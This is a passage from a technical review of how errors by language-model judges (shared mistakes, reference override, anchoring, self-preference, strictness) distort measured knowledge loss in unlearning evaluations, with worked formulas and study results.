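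Ratings showed a similar pattern in a second experiment, in which Vaugrante and Hagendorff had the ten models rate hundreds of sentences for sentiment and toxicity. People agreed less about toxicity (alpha of 0.68) than about sentiment (0.86), and so did the judges. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average ratings of two judge designs differed by 0.22 points for toxicity and 0.09 for sentiment.

The choice of scale caused much of the disagreement about toxicity. When the scale ran from −3 to 3, judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the judges treated zero as "neutral" and so gave it to harmless sentences, when it was supposed to be the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. The problem shrank when the prompt explained what the scores meant.

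### Errors that judges share

The rate at which two judges disagree sets a lower limit on their average error rate, but no useful upper limit. If they disagree on 6% of answers, as in Maccoby and Wang's check, at least one of them is wrong on each of those answers, so their error rates average at least 3%. The average could be far higher if they also make many of the same mistakes.

The results of Vaugrante and Hagendorff make it possible to estimate how often that happens. When there are only two possible verdicts, two judges disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong. The share of answers on which they disagree is therefore

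d = e₁ + e₂ − 2b,

where e₁ and e₂ are their error rates and b is the share of answers that both get wrong. The average error rate was 3.52%, and two models disagreed on 4.1% of answers on average. This gives b = (3.52 + 3.52 − 4.1) / 2 = 1.47%, or about 9 of the 600 answers.

When one judge was wrong, a second judge using another model was also wrong about 42% of the time. If the errors were independent, that figure would be 3.5%, and both judges would be wrong on 0.12% of the answers (0.0352²). The real overlap may be larger still, because the truth labels can't be used to detect any error that all 60 designs shared. Judges may share errors because they learned from similar texts, and a faulty reference answer can mislead all of them.

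### What a panel can correct

A panel of judges can take a majority vote. If each of three judges is wrong with probability e, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³.

For e = 3.5%, the panel's error rate is 0.36%, so it would make about 2 errors in 600 verdicts, compared with 21 for a single judge. Shared errors remove much of this benefit. In the following illustration, each judge still makes 21 errors, but some of these are on answers that all the judges get wrong, and only the remaining errors are independent.

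| Answers that fool every judge | Errors of one judge | Errors of a panel of three | Errors of a panel of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 21 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 21 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| 15 | 21 | 15.2 | 15.0 |

Adding two more judges helps a lot when the judges' errors are independent, but hardly at all when they share most of their errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's figures imply an overlap close to that in the row with nine shared errors.

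Real errors needn't follow this pattern, because two judges may misjudge an answer that the third gets right. If t is the share of answers that all three get wrong, the majority is wrong on 3b − 2t of the answers, since 3b counts those answers three times, once for each pair of judges. Because t must lie between 0 and b, an average panel of three would make between 9 and 26 errors in 600 verdicts when b is 1.47%. At best, it would remove a little over half of a single judge's errors. At worst, it would make more errors than a single judge, because different pairs of judges would keep outvoting the one that was right.

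A vote also doesn't remove a bias that most judges on a panel share. Seven of the ten models in the table above inflate the score, so a panel chosen from them at random will probably inflate it too.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend combining two or three models, by averaging ratings or by majority vote, but they tested panels only by averaging sentiment and toxicity ratings. Using three different models with freely chosen prompts and scales reduced the average bias by 37.0% for sentiment and 34.6% for toxicity. If the judges' biases were independent and centred on zero, the expected reduction would be about 42%, so these panels did nearly as well as independent judges would have.

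When all three models used the same prompt and scale, the reductions were only 27.9% and 18.6%, so sharing these seems to push different models in the same direction. Using one model with three different prompts helped less than using three models. Most of the benefit came from adding the second judge, and judges beyond the third added little.

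## Where systematic grading bias comes from

An error is random if it is equally likely to fall on any answer, and systematic if it falls more often on one kind of answer, topic or model. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 30 of 1,000 right answers. If the errors are random, a topic with 50 of those answers will lose one or two. If all 30 errors fall on that topic, the model will seem to have lost 60% of its knowledge of that topic. The overall score is 97% in both cases. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that results can become biased or unstable, especially when a judge performs unevenly across the test set. Asking more questions of the same kind evens out random errors but does not remove a bias.

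### Gaps in the judge's knowledge

A judge without a reference answer can rely only on its own knowledge. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters. Financial professionals wrote 160 of the study's questions, with answers, and another 40 on maths and reasoning came from an older test called MT-Bench. Six models answered all the questions, and human experts graded the 1,200 responses. Five of the models then served as judges. The experts' grades showed which questions each judge could answer correctly itself.

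The table gives Cohen's kappa between judge and experts.

| Judge | No reference, judge could answer | No reference, judge couldn't answer | Expert reference, judge could answer | Expert reference, judge couldn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
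| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer. This is a serious weakness in unlearning tests that ask about obscure facts. With an expert's reference, even the small Qwen model agreed with the experts more closely than GPT-4o did without one. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the experts, since three people graded each response and all three gave the same clear verdict on only 54% of responses.

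Letting the judge write its own reference doesn't solve the problem. In a second task, where judges picked the correct one of two responses, GPT-4o's kappa on questions it couldn't answer was 0.30 without a reference and 0.16 with its own answer as the reference. MT-Bench came with references written by GPT-4, and 15 of the 40 that Krumdick and colleagues checked were wrong or badly reasoned. However, GPT-4o references that experts had confirmed worked almost as well as those written by people (a kappa of 0.61 against 0.69). Checking a reference matters more than who writes it, and takes less work than writing every answer from scratch.

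### When the judge overrides the reference

A judge can be shown the reference and still grade by what it learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference*. For each question, they paired the true reference with a false replacement and wrote one answer to match each. The judge saw all four combinations of reference and answer, and was supposed to accept an answer only if it matched the reference shown. A random replacement was any answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and a plausible replacement was a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5.

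Lee and colleagues tested thirteen judges on four sets of questions. The largest drops were on SciQ, a set of science questions. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for five of the judges.

| Judge | True reference | Random false reference | True reference | Plausible false reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 99.1 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 92.0 | 78.8 |
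| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 91.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 99.4 | 98.1 |

Half of the answers match the reference shown, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. The most common error was to reject an answer that matched the false reference. Llama scored only 36.2%, so it must also have accepted at least 28% of the answers that contradicted the reference.

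The judges can evidently follow the instructions when these don't conflict with what they have learned. When Lee and colleagues used a judge's own wrong answer as the false reference, the drop almost disappeared. The drop was larger when the false reference was a famous person, and smaller on questions about facts that change quickly, for which a judge probably has weaker expectations. With random replacements, stronger instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points. The same request helped with plausible replacements.

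GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on each of the four sets, so this bias is small in at least one newer judge. Random replacements are also an extreme test, since real references are rarely absurd. The bias matters most when a reference is true but contradicts a common mistake. If a judge has learned the wrong date for an event, it may reject the answer of a model that still gives the right one, and the evaluator will record a loss on the retain set. Invented facts, such as the biographies in TOFU, should trigger this bias less because the judge has learned nothing that contradicts them.

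Overriding the reference can occasionally help. Krumdick and colleagues also gave judges references that people had altered to be wrong. In a few cases, the judge detected the error and graded the answer correctly. More often, the false reference led judges to reject right answers. References taken from unrelated questions didn't have this effect, so a slightly wrong reference can do more damage than an irrelevant one.

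### Plausible wrong answers

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) measured how often judges accept wrong answers when they have no reference. Four judges with 9 to 13 billion parameters graded short answers to PopQA, a set of questions mostly about people, places and works. The answers came from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. Each judge gave a probability that an answer was correct, and accepted the answer if that probability was above 0.5. The judges accepted between 18% and 55% of the wrong answers and rejected between 4% and 25% of the right ones.

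The rates also varied with the model being graded. The Mistral judge accepted 36% of the Qwen model's wrong answers and 55% of Llama's. Llama answered more questions correctly, so its remaining mistakes may have been harder to spot.

Asking for strictness in the prompt made little difference. When told to accept an answer only if it was fully correct and the judge was certain, the Qwen judge still accepted 68% and 76% of the two models' answers, compared with 70% and 80% before. Raising the required probability did make the judges stricter, but it also made them reject many right answers. At the strictest setting, they accepted only 1% to 3% of wrong answers but rejected 43% to 59% of right ones, which would look like severe damage on a retain set.

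Graders who can see the reference answer have a much easier task, but they still need a rule for borderline answers. *Judging the Judges* (2024), an early study of language model judges, instructed human graders to mark "December" wrong if the reference was "December 20". They were told to accept extra information, such as a place, if it wasn't false, and to ignore unnecessary politeness. A lenient judge may accept "December" because nothing in the answer is untrue.

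Recent checks suggest that judges given a reference answer now grade most short factual answers well. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared a judge with one human annotator and found agreement of 98.0% on questions with a single answer, 99.3% on questions with several answers and 100% on ambiguous questions. These percentages are consistent with about 150 answers of each type, so the true error rate on ambiguous questions could still be as high as 2%. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), eleven people made 3,212 annotations, which agreed with an automatic judge 97.5% of the time on average.

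Not all newer judges are neutral, however. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's comparison, seven of ten models still made the measured score too high, even with a reference.

### The judge's own answers

Krumdick and colleagues found that, on average, judges accepted more wrong answers when grading their own responses than those of other models. This happened with every type of reference. The gap was especially large when the judge had no reference or used one it had written, and an expert's reference made it smaller.

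A model may accept its own wrong answers because it learned something false, not necessarily because it prefers its own style. For example, a model that has learned the wrong date for an event will give that date in its answer and may then accept it when grading. Related models could share the mistake. That would explain why a good reference answer helps, since it gives the judge the correct fact.

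In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge their own and one another's responses to 500 open-ended requests. The judges saw two responses at a time and chose the better one. GPT-4o gave its own responses a win rate of 0.26, while the average across judges for those responses was 0.42. GLM-4-Flash gave its own responses 0.34, while the average was 0.18. Zhang and colleagues report these as relative differences of −38% and +90%, but both are 16 percentage points.

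So the bias can go in either direction, and a model that underrates itself would be evidence against a general rule of self-preference. The average of the other judges isn't a true standard either, because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, it will reflect any bias that most of them share, such as a preference for long answers. The requests were also open-ended, so the result is better evidence of the judges' taste than of how well they check facts.

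Using the original model to grade its altered version can also bias the results. Unlearning or further training may make the altered model's answers less like the original's. If the original scores familiar answers higher, it would then grade knowledge as lost even where the facts have survived.

### Length, hedging and tone

Lee and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges favoured longer answers, well-formatted answers and answers without expressions of uncertainty. Any of these preferences can distort a comparison, because changing a model often changes its style. For example, a model might first answer "Bridget Bishop" and, after further training, answer "It was probably Bridget Bishop". The name is the same, but a judge that penalises the hedge will mistake a change in confidence for lost knowledge. A judge can also miss lost knowledge if a model becomes more fluent while its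 answers become less accurate. Plain refusals are less affected, since judges grade them easily.

Longer answers are sometimes better. Yue and Vance trained a Llama model with rewards from a judge, OLMo, which favoured full sentences. The model's answers to one set of questions grew from 15 to 29 characters on average. Of the questions it had previously got wrong and still answered, 34% were now right according to a separate check, compared with 12% when the rewards came from a list of correct answers. Yue and Vance read fourteen of the new answers. Most were plain corrections of a year or a place, though a few had been marked too leniently. An evaluator who treated every advantage of longer answers as bias would have removed a real improvement.

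Style has less influence on verdicts when answers are short and the judge has a reference answer. In *Why Don't You Know?*, the judge and annotator agreed on 98% of answers, so all biases together can account for at most 2% of verdicts in that sample.

### Specialist fields and other languages

Agreement is high on names and dates, but not on every subject. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) compares judges with a human annotator on 330 answers about climate finance. Each answer was graded as correct, incomplete or incorrect, and the judges were given the reference answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 68.7% agreement under the strict measure and 83.9% when "incomplete" also counted as a match. A small Llama model that was given the question reached 54.2% and 84.4%. Claude did better only under the strict measure, which suggests that the main difficulty was deciding when an answer was complete.

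*Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tests language models as judges on Brazilian bar exams that humans had already graded. OpenAI's o1 closely matched the perfect score of 10 in criminal law, but gave 7.50 in civil law, where the human grade was 6.10. In labour law the totals were identical, although the scores for individual questions differed by 0.24 on average. These results show that a judge can look reliable in one branch of a subject and not in another, but three exams are too few to establish that o1 is lenient in civil law.

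*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that automatic grading differed substantially from human grading on a Polish exam for members of the national board that hears public procurement appeals. The language, the legal content or the long written answers could explain the difference, and the comparison can't separate them. The results of Krumdick and colleagues suggest that a reference answer written by an expert can make up for much of a judge's lack of specialist knowledge. It is less clear how much a reference answer helps when the grade depends on the quality of an argument.

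Suppose a retain set covers history, finance and law, and the judge grades history answers accurately but rejects many incomplete answers in law. A change that only shortens the model's answers may then make it appear to have lost its legal knowledge.

### Earlier scores left in the prompt

A judge's verdict can also depend on text unrelated to the answer. In anchoring, an estimate tends to move towards a number seen beforehand, even an irrelevant one. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an earlier score shifts judges' verdicts in this way.

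The researchers wrote 20 tasks in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions, and used one fixed answer for each. Eight judges scored these answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt contained only the task, the answer and the grading rules. Another also described the answer as a revision and gave the attempt number and an earlier score. A program drew that score at random from 0 to 3.99, so it was always below the pass mark and was unrelated to the answer's quality. The experiment produced 185,271 valid gradings.

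| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share of answers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 points |

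For seven of the eight judges, the 95% interval for the change in score lay entirely below zero, though for two the effect was tiny. The average drop was 0.338 on factual questions but only 0.047 in code review. The judges graded the same 20 answers repeatedly, so the large number of gradings doesn't make up for the small number of texts.

GPT-4.1 scored one piece of creative writing lower whenever the prompt included an earlier score, and the drop was almost the same whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary, however, its new score rose by about 0.27 for each additional point in the earlier score. The experiment can't show that the earlier score alone caused the drops, because the prompt also contained the attempt number. It also doesn't show what a high earlier score would do.

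Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested labels, which are closer to the verdicts in a knowledge test. They used messages that people had sorted into three categories for a company's compliance system. On 219 messages, GPT-4.1 was right 76.3% of the time without an earlier label in the prompt and 68.5% with a wrong one. It switched to the wrong label on 17 (10.18%) of the 167 messages it had first labelled correctly. On another 222 messages, which an older classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% without seeing the old label and 11.3% when shown it.

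A warning to ignore earlier results had mixed effects. On the 219 messages, accuracy with the warning was 74.4% whether or not the prompt contained a wrong label. Only one summary was used to test the warning with scores, and the drop there was 0.457 with the warning and 0.429 without it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased that drop to 0.633.

The obvious safeguard is to leave earlier scores out of the judge's prompt. An evaluator can easily overlook this if a program inserts its full record of each question into the next prompt. The evaluator might grade the original model using a prompt without scores and the changed model using one that includes the first result, and the two scores would differ even for identical answers. Grading several answers in one call could have a related effect, because the judge's earlier verdicts stay in its context, but Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't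 test this.

### When a judge trains the model

A biased judge can make a model seem to know more or less than it does. If developers use the judge's verdicts as a reward in training, the bias can also change the model. Yue and Vance studied this in 814 training runs with the same Qwen and Llama models, which they call students.

The students learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. An accepted answer received a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering was the better choice only if the student expected its answer to be accepted more than half the time. Each run trained the student on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others.

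#### Wrong answers stay with their questions

On the training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. The student had learned which mistakes this judge would reward. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, so the student had mostly memorised individual answers.

A grader with no knowledge, which used a fixed formula to reward an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, produced the same pattern. It accepted 83% to 85% of wrong answers from models trained on its rewards when the questions came from training, but only 35% to 36% on new questions, the rate expected by chance. An evaluator who reuses both the training questions and the training judge will therefore greatly overestimate what the model knows, and using new questions removes most of this error.

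Correct verdicts didn't carry over much to new questions either. Students whose graders had the right answers got only about one more answer in a hundred right than students without such a grader.

#### A whole category goes missing

At the usual threshold, the judges were so lenient that students learned to answer almost everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained student's answers. For one judge, Qwen3.5-9B, this raised the threshold on Llama's questions to a probability of 0.98. The judge gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, so it rejected that answer.

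Seventeen of the training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered twelve of them correctly before training, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. Yue and Vance then tested the trained model on former states that hadn't appeared in training. It now refused to give 98% of the 187 capitals it had known, including those of Yugoslavia and Austria-Hungary, but only 1% of the capitals of present-day states.

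To check that the twelve answers were responsible, they replaced the judge with a fixed list of another judge's verdicts and changed only the verdicts on those twelve.

| Right answers rejected, out of 12 | Known capitals Llama refused | Known capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure is the average of two runs, which sometimes differed widely. With no rejections, for example, Llama refused 9% in one run and 54% in the other. Strictness alone also causes some loss. When Yue and Vance rejected right answers at random until students abstained equally often, Llama refused 50% of the former capitals and Qwen 19%. The result was even clearer in a more lenient version of the experiment, where Llama refused 5% of the capitals if the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% if it rejected them all.

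Llama still contained the knowledge. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused to answer.

#### Why the totals hid the loss

The judge affected which questions the student refused more than how many. At the strictest setting, for every 100 new questions, students trained with judges refused 25.5 whose answers they knew, compared with 26.6 for students trained with equally strict random rejections. Students trained with judges refused more of these questions in the categories their judge distrusted and fewer in others, so their totals looked normal for a strict grader.

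Llama also knew only 11 former capitals among the 750 regular test questions, so losing all of them would change the overall rates by just 1.5 percentage points. In the more lenient experiment, students that refused 90% of the separate list of former capitals abstained on 6% of the regular questions, compared with 8% for students that kept those capitals. Someone who looked only at that abstention rate would have preferred the students with the missing category.

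The problem is visible at the strictest setting, because Llama refused 61% of all new questions. It is harder to notice at a milder threshold, where a judge accepts as many answers as a list of correct answers would. With two of the four judges, Llama abstained on only about a quarter of questions at this threshold but refused 42% and 38% of the former capitals, with single runs ranging from 10% to 68%. With the other two judges, the losses were only 3% and 7%. There was almost no such loss at the usual threshold.

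A majority vote of five judges didn't help at the strictest setting. It removed 85% of the known former capitals in Qwen and 95% in Llama, because the judges had rejected many of the same answers. Questions about which country a place is in showed a similar effect. Students trained with judges refused 83% of new questions of this kind that Llama had answered correctly in at least 31 of 32 attempts. Students trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with a list of correct answers refused 3%.

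#### Training without a judge

As an alternative, Yue and Vance used the student's own answers from before training, sampling 32 for each question. If at least 20 agreed, they rewarded the student for giving that answer. Otherwise, they rewarded it only for saying "I don't know". This method didn't need a judge or any correct answers.

Averaged over six combinations of student and question set, the result was 0.2 points below training with a list of correct answers, on a scale where 100 means every answer is right. The 95% interval ran from 1.1 points below to 0.7 above. The students refused 11% of the known former capitals with Llama and 9% with Qwen, compared with 98% and 82% for the strict Qwen judge.

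The method depends on how well the student's agreement with itself reflects what it knows. On one question set, Qwen often repeated the same wrong answer and scored 3.4 points lower than with correct answers. Requiring 27 matching answers instead of 20 restored performance, but finding the right threshold takes some questions with known answers. A judge with access to the reference still scored 3.1 points higher on average than the student's own vote, and its students refused none of the known former capitals.

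The models were small, the answers were short, and only two categories were lost. Yue and Vance also tried a task in which a model learns when to refuse requests, but the judges' rejections didn't concentrate in particular categories. It is therefore unclear whether the same kind of loss occurs outside factual questions.

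## How judge errors change the measured loss

An evaluator measures a loss by subtracting one score from another. The judge's errors usually shift the two scores by different amounts, so they don't cancel out. This is because a model that has lost knowledge gives the judge more wrong answers to accept and fewer right ones to reject.

### From the true score to the measured score

Suppose a share p of a model's answers is right. The judge accepts these answers apart from the share r that it falsely rejects. The other answers, 1 − p of the total, are wrong, and the judge accepts a share a of them. The share of all answers that it accepts is therefore

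q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a.

Epidemiologists have long used this formula for screening tests that miss some cases and raise some false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rearranges it into a straight line:

q = a + (1 − a − r)p

If a judge accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction r of correct ones, a model that knows nothing scores a, and a model that knows everything scores 1 − r. Each percentage point of true knowledge adds 1 − a − r points to the score. With a = 10% and r = 5%, scores range from 10% to 95%, and each percentage point of true knowledge adds 0.85 points.

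Suppose a model answered 80 of 100 questions correctly before a change and 60 after it.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | True score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 76 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 80% | 78% |
| After | 57 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 60% | 61% |

The true drop is 20 points, but the measured drop is 17. If a and r stay the same, the first term of the straight line cancels out in the subtraction, which leaves

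measured drop = (1 − a − r) × true drop.

A judge with fixed error rates therefore makes a loss look smaller, whichever kind of error it makes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a much worse judge, with a = 30% and r = 10%. With that judge, a 20-point drop would appear as 12 points.

A judge can also give the right score but the wrong loss. False acceptances and false rejections balance when p = a / (a + r), which is two-thirds for the judge in the table. If an evaluator checked this judge on a model that answers two-thirds of the questions correctly, the score would be right on average, but the judge would still understate any loss by 15%.

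Using relative changes, as Thede and colleagues do in CapTrack, corrects for false rejections but not for false acceptances. False rejections reduce both scores by the same proportion, so they cancel out when the evaluator divides the drop by the first score. A true fall from 80% to 70% is a relative loss of 12.5%, which counts as major forgetting in CapTrack's bands. With the judge that has a = 30% and r = 10%, the measured fall would be from 78% to 72%, a relative loss of 7.7%, which counts as moderate.

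This kind of shrinkage may be why GPT-4o's scores covered a narrower range than people's in the test by Li and colleagues. But as long as a + r is below 100%, the model with more knowledge still gets a higher score on average. So if a judge puts two models in the wrong order, the cause must be either chance or a difference in the judge's error rates for the two models.

### Losses counted question by question

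Errors have a different effect when the evaluator lists the lost questions one by one. In the example above, suppose the model answered 60 questions correctly both times, lost 20 and never knew the other 20. If the judge's errors in the two rounds are independent, the number of questions that appear to go from right to wrong is:

| Questions | Number | Chance of an apparent loss | Apparent losses |
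|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then wrong | 20 | 0.95 × 0.90 | 17.1 |
| Right both times | 60 | 0.95 × 0.05 | 2.9 |
| Wrong both times | 20 | 0.10 × 0.90 | 1.8 |
| Total | 100 | | 21.8 |

The list has about 22 questions, of which about 17 are real losses and nearly 5 are mistakes. It omits about 3 other real losses. The judge would also report nearly 5 questions as newly learned, although the model learned nothing. The average score therefore falls by 17 points, which understates the loss, while the list overstates it. If the model had lost nothing and still scored 80%, the list would contain 5 or 6 questions.

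These figures are close to the worst case for an unchanged model. If a model repeats an answer word for word and the judge repeats its verdict, any error occurs in both rounds and no false loss appears. But some judges don't repeat their verdicts. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports the results of rerunning fixed judges with randomness set to zero. On Arena-Hard, a test in which judges compare responses, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between identical runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. The rates for factual answers may be lower, because checking a name against a reference is more clear-cut than comparing responses. An evaluator can check this by grading the original model's answers twice and counting the apparent losses.

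### When the error rates change with the model

So far, a and r have been the same before and after the change. But an altered model often writes differently, which may make its answers harder or easier for the judge to grade. The following cases all start from a true score of 80% and a measured score of 78%.

| After the change | True score | a | r | Measured score | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
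| Same error rates | 60% | 10% | 5% | 61% | 17 points |
| More false acceptances | 60% | 20% | 5% | 65% | 13 points |
| More false rejections | 60% | 10% | 15% | 55% | 23 points |
| More false rejections, no loss | 80% | 10% | 15% | 70% | 8 points |

The false acceptance rate could double if the original model's wrong answers are obviously wrong but the altered model's are fluent and nearly right. An altered model might also contradict itself more often. The judge prompt that Singh and colleagues use accepts self-contradictory answers, which count as false acceptances if the aim is to measure reliable knowledge.

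The judge's false rejection rate could rise from 5% to 15% if the altered model hedges, switches to another language or spells names differently. It could also rise if the alteration damages the model's writing, because a judge told to reject gibberish may reject a correct answer that trails off into repetition.

In the last row, the model has lost no knowledge, but the judge rejects 12 of its 80 right answers instead of 4, so the evaluator reports a loss of 8 points. The evaluator cannot tell this from a real loss by looking at the two scores.

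The size of the distortion follows from a formula that Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, applies to language model studies. He defines the signed error of a score as the false acceptances minus the false rejections, each as a share of all answers:

b = (1 − p)a − pr

Since the measured score is p + b, the error in the drop is

measured drop − true drop = b_before − b_after.

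In the first row of the table, b is −2 points before the change and +1 after it, so the measured drop is 3 points too small. This difference doesn't show in the judge's overall accuracy, which is above 90% in both rounds.

Crayton found a distortion of this sort when he compared prompts instead of models. He asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists, and an automatic scorer recorded whether they made unsupported claims. The scorer applied fixed rules and sent unclear responses to a DeepSeek judge. On a balanced sample of 288 responses, it agreed with a second language model, which served as the reference, 92.4% of the time. But the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% to 33.3%, depending on the prompt. (The samples for each prompt were so small that chance could explain this range.)

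He then had the reference model grade responses from the same 300 model-question pairs under several prompts. One prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge, and a neutral one only asked it to reconsider. The first prompt increased unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the automatic scorer, but by only 2.3 points according to the reference model. The 95% interval for the smaller estimate was −3.2 to 7.8, so there may have been no increase. Two other comparisons had the same direction under both scorers. No person graded these responses, so the experiment shows that the result depended on the scorer, but it doesn't show that the reference model was right.

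A judge can also make many errors at nearly equal rates across models. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tests whether models recommend items that exist in a catalogue. The judge made 8 false acceptances and 16 false rejections, which lowered the overall score by 4.0 points. The errors lowered the score by 4.1 points for Claude, which comes from the same company as the judge, and by 3.9 points for the other three models. Both scores were too low, but a comparison between Claude and the others would be off by only 0.2 points.

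### Opposite effects on the forget and retain sets

When a judge marks a wrong answer as correct, the model looks more knowledgeable than it is. This looks like a success if the model was supposed to keep the fact, and a failure if it was supposed to forget it.

| Error in the score after the change | Retain set | Forget set |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | Hides damage | Makes successful removal look incomplete |
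| False rejection | Makes intact knowledge look damaged | Makes failed removal look successful |

The forget and retain sets are also sensitive to different errors. Each additional point in the false acceptance rate a raises the score by 1 − p points, and each additional point in the false rejection rate r lowers it by p points. False acceptances therefore matter most on the forget set after successful unlearning, where p is low, and false rejections matter most on a largely intact retain set, where p is high.

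In a hypothetical choice between two judges, the lenient judge has a = 10% and r = 1%, and the strict judge has a = 1% and r = 10%. Unlearning leaves the model with 2% of the forget set and reduces its retain score from 60% to 50%.

| | Truth | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set, after | 2% | 11.8% | 2.8% |
| Retain set, before | 60% | 63.4% | 54.4% |
| Retain set, after | 50% | 54.5% | 45.5% |
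| Drop on the retain set | 10 points | 8.9 points | 8.9 points |

The measured drop on the retain set is the same with both judges because a and r add up to 11% for each. Their scores differ on the forget set, where evaluators usually report the remaining score and not the drop. With the lenient judge, the model appears to have kept about six times as much knowledge as it really has. A developer could respond by unlearning more aggressively and damage the model for no reason.

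The strict judge comes closer to the truth here, but it would be the worse choice if unlearning had failed. If the model still knew 50% of the forget set, the strict judge would report 45.5% and the lenient one 54.5%. Someone who has to guarantee that private data is gone may prefer the lenient judge, because it overstates what remains. For the retain set, a judge that leans towards rejecting answers is the cautious choice, since it is less likely to miss damage. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's 60 judge designs show that the prompt alone can considerably change how strict a judge is, so it is easy to change this by accident.

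### Two changes in one ranking

Unlearning studies often report which method forgets best, so judge errors matter most when they change the ranking of methods. Singh and colleagues report that switching from ROUGE to a language model judge changed the ranking on RWKU, the test about famous people. Their ranking table compares ROUGE with worst-case scoring by the judge, so it changes both who grades the answers and how many phrasings of each question count. Their other results allow these two effects to be separated. The table below shows scores in per cent on RWKU's direct questions, where lower means better forgetting. DPO and NPO are both based on preference training.

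| Method | ROUGE | Judge, single questions | Judge, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 1.6 | 0.0 | 22.1 |
| DPO | 19.6 | 28.2 | 42.0 |
| NPO | 22.3 | 24.4 | 50.4 |
| Gradient ascent, mild version | 34.6 | 40.5 | 68.7 |

ROUGE ranks DPO ahead of NPO. The judge reverses them when it grades single questions, and worst-case scoring restores the original order. The published ranking lists DPO third and NPO fourth under both ROUGE and worst-case scoring, so it doesn't show either change.

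For direct questions, the published table shows only one change of order, between GradDiff and JensUn. GradDiff is slightly ahead under ROUGE, with 1.6 against 1.8, but JensUn is well ahead under worst-case scoring, with 6.1 against 22.1. The judge can't have caused this by itself, because it gave GradDiff 0.0 on single questions, the lowest possible score. The additional phrasings must have either brought out facts that GradDiff had only hidden or given the judge more chances to accept a wrong answer.

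The reversal of DPO and NPO depends on very few answers. The percentages fit a set of 131 questions, which would mean that the judge accepted 37 of DPO's answers and 32 of NPO's. If it had falsely accepted five of DPO's answers and made no other mistakes, the two methods would really be tied. With so few questions, chance could also explain the gap. Even the worst-case gap is only 11 questions. On RWKU's fill-in-the-blank questions, both methods had a ROUGE score of 22.5, and the judge put DPO slightly ahead both on single questions (31.9 against 33.7) and in the worst case (48.2 against 55.4).

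### When changing the judge changes little

Singh and colleagues also changed only the judge, regrading answers with Gemini 3.1 Flash instead of Gemini 2.5 Flash. No score moved by more than one point. The original model's worst-case score rose from 76% to 77%, the score of the model unlearned with RMU rose from 12% to 13%, and JensUn stayed at 0%. Because both non-zero scores rose by the same amount, the measured drop for RMU was 64 points with either judge. Two alternative prompts didn't change any score.

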